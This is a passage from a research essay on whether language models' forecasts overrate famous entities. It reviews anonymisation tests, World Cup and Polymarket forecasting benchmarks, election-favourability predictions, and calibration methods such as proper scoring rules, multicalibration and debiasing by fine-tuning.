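The researchers measured the loss with 2,488 transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. All the calls took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised what followed. It estimated how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade each company's credit rating within a year, once from the original transcript and once from each of two anonymised versions. In one, software replaced names, numbers, dates and places with labels. In the other, a language model masked the identifying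 details and reworded the text where necessary.

The model predicted downgrades best from the original text. A one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade when it read the original, compared with 4.7 or 4.9 points when it read anonymised text, depending on the version. The anonymised estimates added no detectable information beyond the estimate from the original.

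Names and numbers each accounted for much of the loss. The figure rose from 4.7 to 5.8 points when the software masked everything except the names of people and organisations. Leaving only the numbers and dates unmasked had the same effect.

Anonymisation also made the model's assessments more pessimistic. The model scored ten credit-risk factors and quoted evidence for each. When it found evidence on a factor in both versions, though not always the same passage, it tended to rate the risk of a downgrade higher in the anonymised one. With the software's labels, its risk scores for factors such as debt and liquidity rose by three to four percentage points. Companies therefore seem to benefit slightly when the text includes their identities and figures. These averages don't show whether famous companies benefit more than obscure ones.

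Wu and colleagues found the same loss of information with GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, and in predictions of share returns from news headlines. Glasserman and Lin found the reverse with GPT-3.5 for the period before its training data ended. Newer models may be better at using what they know about a company. The methods also differ. Glasserman and Lin removed only companies and their products, while Wu and colleagues removed the numbers too.

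Masking a name also does not always hide the company. GPT-4o-mini could still identify 67% of the firms after the software replaced their names with labels, compared with 9% after the more thorough rewriting. The firms it recognised were presumably the better-known ones. If so, simple masking hides obscure companies but leaves famous ones recognisable, and a test that relies on it could preserve the bias it was meant to remove.

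## Do forecasts of events lean toward famous names?

Language models that could search the web forecast matches at the 2026 World Cup about as well as betting markets did. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on all 104 matches. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to a win, a draw and a defeat. Lower scores are better, and giving each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497 two hours before kick-off, compared with 0.498 for bookmakers' final odds. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529.

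Models have a smaller advantage over simple guessing when they answer broader questions from memory. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 on events after its training data ended, on a scale where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Always answering with the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216.

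Stronger models have appeared since these tests. In any case, average scores can't show whether forecasts lean toward famous names.

### The residual test

A direct test would use the residual:

residual = outcome − forecast

A forecast's residual is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) minus the predicted probability. If a model gives a team a 60% chance, the residual is 0.4 if the team wins and −0.6 if it doesn't. A well-calibrated model's residuals average zero. If the model overrates famous teams, their residuals should be lower on average than those of obscure teams with the same chance of winning.

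Suppose a model gives 100 famous teams and 100 obscure ones a 60% chance each.

| Forecasts | Famous teams that win | Obscure teams that win | Average residuals | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lean | 60 | 60 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Lean toward fame | 54 | 66 | −0.06 and +0.06 | 12 points |
| Same lean, but all forecasts too low | 62 | 74 | +0.02 and +0.14 | 12 points |

In the last row, even the famous teams win more often than forecast. Someone who checked only those teams would think the model underrated them and miss its lean toward famous names.

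Strength has to stay fixed too, because famous teams are often strong. A model that ignores fame but gives every strong team 5 points too many will have lower residuals for famous teams, just because more of them are strong. A regression can compare teams with the same market price:

residual = a + b × fame + c × market probability + error

A negative b means the model leans toward famous teams. One possible measure of fame is the base-10 logarithm of a team's Wikipedia page views in the year before the tournament. If b were −0.03, a team with ten times the page views of another at the same price would do 3 percentage points worse relative to its forecast.

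One tournament has too few matches for a precise answer. Researchers could compare the forecast for the more famous team with the result in each of the 104 matches. Because single results depend heavily on luck, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and their average would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Researchers would need more than 600 matches for an 80% chance of detecting an average overrating of 5 points. Testing more models hardly helps, because all their forecasts of a match are compared with the same result.

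Comparing forecasts with market prices instead of results removes most of this luck. But it tests only whether a model favours fame more than bettors do. If bettors overrate famous teams too, a model that copies the odds will pass.

No published study appears to have run either version of this test on language models' forecasts. The little evidence that exists is all indirect.

### A favourite is not the same as a famous team

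The favourite is the team most likely to win according to the odds, whereas fame depends on public attention. A famous team past its best can be the underdog against a little-known team in good form, and a model that predicts a win for the favourite in that match is not following fame. But most favourites at a World Cup are fairly famous, so counting how often models pick the favourite can't show whether their picks follow fame or the odds.

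Betting markets can also have a favourite-longshot bias, which concerns how likely an outcome is, not how famous it is. Bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) earn lower average returns than bets on likely ones, usually interpreted as a sign that prices overstate the longshots' chances. For example, a Polymarket contract that costs 8 cents pays a dollar if the event happens. Buyers break even if such events happen 8% of the time, but lose about 19% of their money if they happen 6.5% of the time.

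Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated the returns on 561 million Polymarket purchases. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and those bought for 90 cents or more gained 0.8 cents. The loss on longshots is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero, and it depends on how contracts are weighted. Longshots lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight but gained 4.1% when related contracts counted as a single event. In sports, longshots made money under both of the main calculations, so one can't assume that football odds have this bias.

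Where prices put favourites' chances too low, this error could hide a lean toward fame, which would put many of the same teams' chances too high. A model that started from these prices and raised the chances of famous teams a little could look well calibrated. Comparing teams at the same price avoids this problem.

### Forecasts made with the odds in view

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast every match about a day ahead. Each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a defeat, and could bet up to 100 virtual dollars.

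The agents' probabilities for the first-listed team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds. None of the four beat the market's Brier score of 0.469, though Claude and Grok came close with 0.471. Claude mentioned the odds in all its forecasts and Gemini in only 12%, but Gemini's probabilities also stayed near the market's. There could still be some bias toward famous teams, because adding three percentage points to every famous team's chances would barely lower the correlation.

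All four agents were underconfident in their top picks, which won more often than the agents predicted. The market was underconfident too. Teams it priced at about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. The agents could have underrated all favourites and still have been biased toward the famous ones, as in the last row of the table.

The underconfidence may not be general. Schröder and colleagues found no consistent miscalibration on the same 104 matches. They also give the market a Brier score of 0.498, well above Ding and colleagues' 0.469, so the two studies must have used different odds or recorded some results differently.

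Ding and colleagues list eight matches in which all four agents backed the favourite and were wrong. Norway beat Brazil, Belgium beat the United States, Spain beat France, and four favourites, including Germany, drew and then lost on penalties. Agents that almost always pick the favourite can all be wrong only when it fails to win, so these misses are not evidence of bias. The favourite was also not always clearly the more famous team, as in the match between France and Spain.

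The list also seems to cover only the knockout stage. Each agent got at least 33 of the 104 matches wrong, and the four disagreed on only eight, so they must have shared at least 25 mistakes.

The bets show more clearly where an agent disagreed with the market. Claude bet against the market's most likely outcome in 58% of its bets, mostly by backing draws and underdogs, and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. The other three agents did so less often, and Grok only five times. Nobody has checked whether the underdogs they backed were famous.

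*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026; not the similarly named study discussed below) gave six models with search access a bookmaker's handicap line and a long file on both teams. The models picked the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. They predicted the right result 63.9% of the time on average, slightly below the 64.4% they would have scored by always picking the favourite.

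Those models predicted only 8 to 14 draws each, although 27 matches were level after 90 minutes. A model that has to name one result will name few draws whether or not it is biased toward winners, because a draw is rarely the most likely of the three results even when it has a good chance. The probabilities in Schröder and colleagues' study were much closer to the actual results, averaging 24.7% for a draw against an observed rate of 27.9%. Single picks can similarly exaggerate a small difference in probability between a more famous team and its opponent.

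### Forecasts from memory

A model that reads the odds can correct a biased memory. If it mixes the two, its forecast is:

forecast = (1 − w) × memory + w × market probability

Suppose the model's memory gives a famous team a 70% chance, the market gives it 60%, and w, the weight on the market, is 0.9. The forecast will be 61%, so a ten-point error in memory will shift it by only one point. Closed-book forecasts are therefore a better place to look for a lean toward famous names.

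*LLM-SoccerArena* contains 4,368 football forecasts. The closed-book prompt gave the teams, date, stage and venue, with an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge of football. A day before kick-off, the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. Giving each result a one-third chance would score 0.667, so forecasts from memory alone achieved about 85% of the improvement over that baseline that forecasts with search did.

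The models' forecasts were also almost as similar to one another without search as with it. The models evidently learned similar estimates of the teams' strength in training, and didn't just copy the same odds. If those estimates are too high for famous teams, averaging several models won't remove the error.

Schröder and colleagues did not sort the errors by fame, and they compared only the open-book forecasts with the odds, so it is unknown whether the closed-book forecasts overrated historically famous teams. The best clues are the models' answers to questions about the whole tournament, which they gave before it began.

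All 28 combinations of model, prompt and search setting, including those with web access, picked Portugal to win its group, which Colombia won. Portugal is the more famous team, but the 28 wrong forecasts all concern one surprising result. In ten of the other eleven groups, all 28 forecasts were right. If each group favourite had a 70% chance of winning, three or four of the twelve would typically fail, so a single failure is little evidence that the forecasts leaned too heavily toward favourites.

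For champion, 18 of the 28 forecasts chose France and only five chose Spain, which won. Both teams are famous, so these picks are weak evidence of a lean toward famous names. The picks in *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) look more like a preference for reputation. Of ten assistants that each predicted the whole tournament once, four chose Brazil, three France, two Argentina and one Spain. Brazil has won more World Cups than any other country, but it lost to Norway in the round of 16. Shianifar and Faiud did not compare the picks with odds, and they couldn't verify which assistants had searched the web. The Brazil picks could also come from an error too small to matter much, since an assistant that gave Brazil a 16% chance and Spain 15% would still have picked Brazil.

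In the similarly named *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), all 13 systems also wrongly picked Brazil as a semi-finalist. They chose France, Spain, Brazil and Argentina, but England took Brazil's place. The systems had to fill in a bracket, so this error could come from a single predicted match between Brazil and England, and England is also well known.

The mistake also depended on how researchers asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 both left England out of their semi-finalists in that study, but named all four correctly in the study by Wang, Bian and colleagues. If the models had a fixed tendency to overestimate Brazil, their picks should have been more consistent, unless the team files in the second study corrected it.

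If a model forecasting from memory clearly overrated past champions, the cause could be outdated information rather than popularity bias. The model's training data covers the teams only up to a cutoff date, so it may overrate a team that has declined since then. Researchers could check this by controlling for each team's strength on that date as well as at kick-off.

The data for the test already exist. Schröder and colleagues have released their forecasts and results with the probabilities they calculated from the odds, and Ding and colleagues have released theirs with the odds for each match. Someone would only have to add a measure of fame for the 48 teams. Data from one tournament could show whether the forecasts favor famous teams more than the betting market does, but would give only a rough indication of whether those teams did worse than forecast.

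### Search can also mislead

Search does not always improve forecasts. In Wang, Gui and colleagues' study, the versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini without search scored slightly higher overall than the versions with it. But the models without search received a package of squads, recent results, news and any available odds, so the comparison was between evidence the researchers chose and evidence the models found.

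Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four older models 150 questions on six subjects, with and without news excerpts from before each question's date. The news raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment from 68% to 40%. These results are only rough indications, because each subject had 25 questions and each change amounts to seven of them.

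One of the errors involved a more prominent namesake. The model was asked whether applications for MATS, a research training programme, would open in March. Without news, it correctly answered yes. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and is easier to find online, and the model changed its answer to no. In this single example, prominence clearly caused the mistake, but the model confused two entities rather than overrating either one.

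Li and colleagues divided their Polymarket questions into three groups by trading volume, which is closer to a measure of fame. On later events, the four Claude models' Brier scores were 0.005 to 0.019 worse for the most heavily traded questions than for the least traded ones. On earlier events, which the models could have read about in training, they did slightly better on the heavily traded questions.

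A Brier score measures the size of an error but not its direction, so it can't show whether the models put famous people's chances too high or too low. Heavily traded questions may just be harder, since people have more reason to trade when the outcome is uncertain. For three of the four models, some of the later events may also have happened before their training data ended. To measure direction, a test could use questions such as whether a particular person will win an election, and check whether the residual is lower for more famous people.

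### Why did models overrate Kamala Harris's popularity?

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, analysed predictions that models made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The models predicted what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers compared these predictions with five opinion polls from July to October.

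All nine sets of predictions for Harris were too high. The median was about 60% favourable, 10 to 15 points above the average poll, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Web access did not reliably help. The predictions for Trump were lower than two of the polls, typically by 5 to 8 points, and higher than the other three.

Fame alone is a poor explanation. If more exposure led to higher predictions, Trump's should have been more inflated than Harris's, because he had dominated political news for a decade and she had become the presidential candidate only that summer. Models may give every well-known person a similar bonus, as they seemed to do with recognised brands, but the study could not test this because it included no obscure politicians.

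A political lean could explain the high predictions for Harris, but it should also have made those for Trump consistently too low. General optimism about how much people like politicians should have raised both. The two together fit the results better. If optimism raised every prediction by 6 points, and a political lean raised Harris's by another 6 and lowered Trump's by 6, the predictions would be 12 points too high for her and about right for him. However, with only two candidates, many other combinations would fit just as well.

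Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had too little information about Harris and extrapolated badly. They also mention unrepresentative training text and safety training as possible causes. The first explanation would resemble GPT-4.1's optimism about Chinese companies whose bad news was probably missing from its training text.

Part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of polls. The models predicted an exit poll of people who had voted, and the researchers scored them against earlier polls, three of which covered all adults. Fewer voters may have been undecided by election day, which could have raised Harris's favourable share. But that should have raised her unfavourable share too, and the models predicted a lower unfavourable share than the polls found.

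A study of several dozen politicians could separate these explanations if it included famous and obscure politicians from both parties, with polls for each. Researchers could then check whether the error changed with fame within the same party. The models in the existing study are several generations old, and newer ones may not make the same mistake.

### Forecasts with the names hidden

Another approach is to ask for the same forecast with and without the names. No published study appears to have done this to measure how fame affects forecasts of awards, elections, start-ups or other news events.

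The nearest example is SocietyBench, an earlier benchmark that Wang, Bian and colleagues describe alongside their football study. Models predict what will happen next in stories based on 25 real events, with names and dates changed to keep them from recalling the outcome. To measure the effect of fame, researchers would also need to test models on the original versions, using events that happened after the models' training data ended.

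Awards and start-ups would be especially useful for testing for this bias. Many have no active betting market, so a model can't use the odds to correct its forecast. A prize jury or an investor may also know much more about a little-known candidate than is available on the web, which leaves more room for the model's forecast to reflect fame instead of merit.

Football would be easier to start with. Wang, Bian and colleagues have released their files on all 48 teams, which include rankings, squads, players' market values and recent results. Researchers could replace the names of countries and players with labels, then give the original and relabeled files to models whose training data ended before the tournament, with search turned off. If the names raised the forecasts for famous teams, the match results would help show whether the increase was justified. The researchers would also have to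 remove most of each team's history, because details such as Brazil's five World Cup titles would identify the team.

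## Does calibration training remove the bias?

A model can be perfectly calibrated on average and still overrate famous entities. Suppose it gives each of 200 events a 60% probability. Of the 100 events involving famous entities, 50 happen, and of the 100 involving obscure ones, 70 happen. The model is perfectly calibrated overall because 120 of the 200 events (60%) happen, but its forecasts are 10 points too high for the famous entities and 10 points too low for the obscure ones.

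This error has little effect on the Brier score. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and the second from the error in the forecast, so a bias of size b adds b² to the score. The model in the example scores 0.24, and forecasts of 50% and 70% would have scored 0.23. A bias of 5 points would add only 0.0025. Training can therefore improve a model's average score a lot while leaving the bias in place, and removing the bias may barely change the score.

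### Three ways to correct the forecasts

The simplest correction is rescaling, which adjusts each stated probability according to past results. If events forecast at 80% happen 70% of the time, every 80% forecast becomes 70%. Rescaling can't help in the example because it uses only the stated probability, so it has to give every 60% forecast the same new value, and the best value is still 60%.

Another method is to train the model on outcomes, with a proper scoring rule as the reward. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper because its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the forecast and p is the true probability, and this is smallest when q equals p. Average absolute error is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected absolute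 error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected absolute error of 0.30.

A model trained with the Brier score would do best in the example by answering 50% for famous entities and 70% for obscure ones. To learn this, it has to recognize which entities are famous, which is probably easy for most models. The famous entities in the training questions also have to succeed less often than the model expects. If they succeed more often, training will teach the model to give fame more weight.

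The model also needs many such questions, because single outcomes are noisy. On a question about a famous entity, a forecast of 50% scores 0.11 better than one of 60% if the event doesn't happen, and 0.09 worse if it does. The average advantage is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 400 questions, or about 1,600 if the bias is 5 points instead of 10.

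The third method is to calibrate each group separately. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes that if the groups don't overlap, this only requires splitting the data and calibrating each part. But a person can be famous, an athlete and a Brazilian at once. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every chosen group, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures the error in each group by comparing each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened. It squares these differences and averages them over the group's forecasts. In the example, this error is 0.01 for famous entities, 0.01 for obscure ones and zero for all of them together.

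*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a similar example of a model that is too confident about academic citations and not confident enough about the capitals of American states, but perfectly calibrated overall. But multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups on the list, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that it can miss others. For example, calibrating a model separately on sport and politics would not stop it from overrating famous people in both.

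The table shows the best each method can do in the example.

| Method | Forecast for famous entities | Forecast for obscure entities | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Rescaling | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Training on outcomes, if the model learns that fame misleads | 50% | 70% | 0.23 |
| Calibration by subject, if fame is equally common in each | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
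| Calibration by fame | 50% | 70% | 0.23 |

Calibrating by fame requires a measure of fame, and the common ones often disagree. It also requires a lot of data. Dividing 7,000 resolved questions by two levels of fame, six subjects and ten ranges of probability leaves an average of about 58 questions per combination, and the margin of error for each can be as large as 13 percentage points.

None of these methods aims to remove an equal-merit gap, since a well-calibrated model can have one.

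### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and confident mistakes cost nothing extra. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

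Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong answer given with the same confidence scores −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

An answer that has a probability p of being right, given with confidence p, has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². The answer most likely to be right therefore earns the most on average, so the reward doesn't favor deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence, even though these are perfectly calibrated. This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and given with zero confidence.

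The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with zero being the best score.

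| Training | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other sets | Accuracy on six other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 0.53 | 39.7% | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| Reward for right answers | 0.37 | 63.0% | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 0.03 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 56.2% |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question it roughly halved the error, to 0.21, which is still large. Prompting alone did much less. When the researchers asked the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

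Two of the other sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, test knowledge of obscure facts, but the main results don't separate famous subjects from obscure ones. A low calibration error can't show whether the bias is gone, because the model in the 60% example has an error of zero.

This training also concerns the model's confidence in its own answers, which is different from its opinion of the entities. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend items from three catalogues and rate their confidence. For films, which are mostly well known, 97% to 99% of the recommended titles were in the catalogue, but average confidence was only 78 to 86 out of 100. For toys, which are mostly obscure, only 39% to 51% were in the catalogue, and average confidence exceeded those figures by 24 to 43 points. Ravikumar notes that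 the models may have been rating the quality of their suggestions rather than the chance that the items existed. Either way, a model can be too sure that an obscure toy exists without thinking too highly of it, so training could correct the overconfidence without affecting how the model rates famous and obscure toys.

### Training forecasters on resolved events

Calibration training can target forecasts directly. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events in politics, geopolitics, economics, business, science and sport. Each question came with news from before the forecast date. The model wrote eight forecasts per question, and training made it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that had led to better scores. The researchers compared five proper scoring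 rules as rewards and tested the trained models on 965 other questions.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No forecast training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which emphasises low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasises probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

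All five rewards improved both measures. The differences between the rewards are less certain, because most of the comparison used one training run per reward.

Part of the improvement seems to have come from a general shift toward lower forecasts. Only about 28% of the events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. If a model's forecasts were too high, lowering them all by the same amount makes it better calibrated but leaves the gap between famous and obscure entities unchanged.

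Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each improvement came from less bias, more information or less noise. Their measure of bias averages over all the questions, so overrating famous entities and underrating obscure ones would cancel out, as in the 60% example. The scores don't rule out such an error either, because a 5-point bias would raise the Brier score by 0.0025, less than the difference between the Brier-trained and spherical-trained models.

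Other researchers have used similar rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses a Brier reward to train agents that forecast the same event on several dates. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 questions that require the model to name the answer, such as the winner of an election. With a Brier reward alone, the model gained little by finding the right answer to hard questions, where its confidence was low. Adding a reward for correct answers improved accuracy without making the Brier score worse. On questions like these, fame could affect both the name the model produces and the probability it gives.

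Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on market prices instead of outcomes because outcomes are noisy. If a fair die lands on six, a forecast of 100% for six scores best, although the correct probability was one in six. To test the effect of this noise, Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, using the true answer as the percentage chance of 100. In one run, the model trained on the random answers did nearly as well as one trained on the true answers, but in another it was closer to a model that got no reward for correct answers.

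Levy then trained on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket. Afterward, the forecasts of a model with 1.5 billion parameters were closer to market prices than those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but if bettors overrate famous candidates, a model trained on prices will learn to overrate them too. The most heavily traded questions probably include few obscure entities.

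None of these studies appears to report calibration separately for famous and obscure entities.

### What other training does to probabilities

Pretraining already uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, to penalize a model for giving the actual next word a low probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that pretrained models are generally well calibrated, and this scoring rule may help explain why. But pretraining scores predictions about text rather than about the world, and a proper scoring rule can correct a bias toward fame only if it scores forecasts against the outcomes they predict.

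The same paper reports that models are much worse calibrated after instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches them to follow requests. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests one reason. When researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it could mostly already answer, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. On unfamiliar material, the two rose together. Models know more about famous subjects, so training them mostly on those subjects might make them overconfident about those subjects in particular, but this is an extrapolation from the experiment.

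Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, measured how post-training, the stages after pretraining, changes probability judgments. They wrote 60 scenarios with no known answer, for example about someone taking an exam, and asked models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. They then calculated:

skew = probability of success + probability of failure − 100

If a model gives a student a 60% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of failing, the two probabilities add up to 110%, so the skew is 10 points. Of 16 models, 14 had a positive skew, ranging from 4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at 10.0. The other two were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

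Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism and a negative one pessimism, but the formula can't distinguish between them. A model that gave a 50% chance of passing and 60% of failing would also have a skew of 10. A model that gave a 90% chance of passing and 10% of failing would have a skew of zero, even if half of such students failed. The skew shows whether a model overstates whichever outcome the question names. For the same reason, this method can't detect a consistent bias toward fame. If a model gives Brazil a 70% chance of knocking out Norway and Norway a 30% chance of knocking out Brazil, the skew is zero whether or not the model overrates Brazil.

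The comparison of models before and after post-training is still useful because it shows that post-training can change forecasts a great deal, in a direction that depends on the model family. The skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs of Qwen models. It rose by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs of Llama models, with the largest rise in the smallest model. Two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training, so their changes are less certain. Nobody has measured whether post-training changes forecasts differently for famous and obscure entities, and the scenarios in *OptimismBench* are about generic people rather than named ones.

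A warning in the prompt had a smaller effect. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the skew. But the skew is calculated from the sum of two estimates, so if both fell by 3.5 points, the warning removed about 7 of the 10 points.

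Abdallah and colleagues used their popular-trap questions to compare a model before and after preference training. The correlation between correctness and popularity was −0.87 for both Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral that others had trained further. The researchers take this as a sign that preference training doesn't help, but the correlation is uninformative on these questions, as explained earlier.

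### Using popularity to correct confidence

A correction can also use popularity directly. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-32B, who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. The researchers measured an entity's popularity by the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia page, and counted the Wikipedia documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer.

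Wrong answers reportedly tend to be more popular than the right ones, but this depends on the subject. For basketball players' birthplaces, GPT-3.5's typical wrong answer was a city with pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the right one, and it repeatedly named the same few cities. Guessing a large city is also sensible when the birthplace is unknown, since more people are born in large cities. For films, GPT-3.5's typical wrong answer was a director with pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the right one.

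The researchers then trained a small neural network to estimate the chance that an answer was right. One version used only the model's confidence, which amounts to rescaling it. Another also used the number of documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The last column of the table shows how often each method correctly classified an answer as right or wrong.

| Information used | Calibration error | Brier score | Correct classifications |
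| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's original confidence | 0.356 | 0.322 | 77.1% |
| Rescaled confidence | 0.052 | 0.158 | 77.1% |
| Confidence and shared documents | 0.050 | 0.123 | 82.6% |

As in the 60% example, rescaling the confidence fixed the average but left another error. Adding the document count after rescaling hardly changed the calibration error but lowered the Brier score by a further 0.035. Using all three popularity measures, including those of the subject and the answer, raised correct classifications to 83.7%. An earlier version of the paper reported an average improvement of 5.24% from popularity signals.

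This is good evidence that popularity contains information that a model's confidence leaves out, but not that models give popularity too much weight. Right answers appeared with the subject in more documents than wrong ones did, so the correction presumably raised confidence in well-documented answers and lowered it in poorly documented ones. PopDebias does roughly the opposite by penalising popular options. Adding the answer's own popularity to the model's confidence raised classification accuracy by only 1.7 points.

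The method probably won't work as well for forecasts. Wikipedia documents mention a film together with its director because that person directed it, so the document count is partly a record of the right answer, and no such record exists for an election that hasn't happened. Even on factual questions, the benefit shrank when Ni and colleagues applied a correction learned on one subject to another. The document count lowered the Brier score only from 0.144 to 0.139 in that test, and the calibration error rose slightly.

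### Can fine-tuning remove a forecasting bias?

The closest demonstration concerns a different bias. People and language models both tend to expect recent trends to continue, even in share prices, where they often don't. Telling models to reason rationally has little effect on this bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, removed most or all of it from Qwen3-32B by training the model on examples of better forecasts. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which cost a few hundred dollars.

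In their first experiment, the model forecast artificial series of numbers. In some series each number was unrelated to the last, and in others changes persisted. Because the researchers had generated the series, they could calculate the best forecast exactly and use it as the training target. They tested for overreaction by checking whether the model's forecasts tended to be too high after it raised them and too low after it lowered them. If the model raises a forecast by 10 and the forecast then tends to be about 4.6 too high, the test's coefficient is −0.46. A forecaster who uses the information properly has a coefficient of zero.

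Before training, the coefficient ranged from −0.456 for series with no persistence to −0.260 for the most persistent ones. After training on about 30,000 examples, it ranged from −0.073 to −0.027, and none of the coefficients differed significantly from zero. The test used new series, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers.

In the second experiment, the model saw 12 months of returns for a company in the S&P 500 and forecast the next month's return. Before training, a return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised the forecast by 3.9 points. The researchers then trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024. After training, the same difference lowered the forecast by 1.2 points, because the model had learned that shares that have just done well often do worse the next month. A drop of 1.2 points is correct only if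 returns reversed by that much in the test period.

This shows that training can remove a bias that prompting doesn't, and that the correction can last for years beyond the training data. But there are several reasons why the same method might not remove a bias toward fame:

- The prompts contained only numbers. Gao and colleagues left out company names and dates to keep the model from recalling what happened next, so the model had no opportunity to learn anything about fame.
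- The cause of the error was in the prompt. A model can see last month's return, but it usually has to recall from memory how famous a company is.
- The first experiment had exact targets. For an election or a product launch, researchers have only the outcome, or a market price that may share the bias.
- Past returns mean much the same thing for every company in the index. Fame is a good clue in some subjects and a poor one in others, so a correction learned on shares could make forecasts of elections worse.

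Fine-tuning on company names and later returns would be a closer test, but it would need many companies. A model trained on a few hundred could learn that particular firms did badly after 2001 without learning anything general about famous firms.

### A direct test

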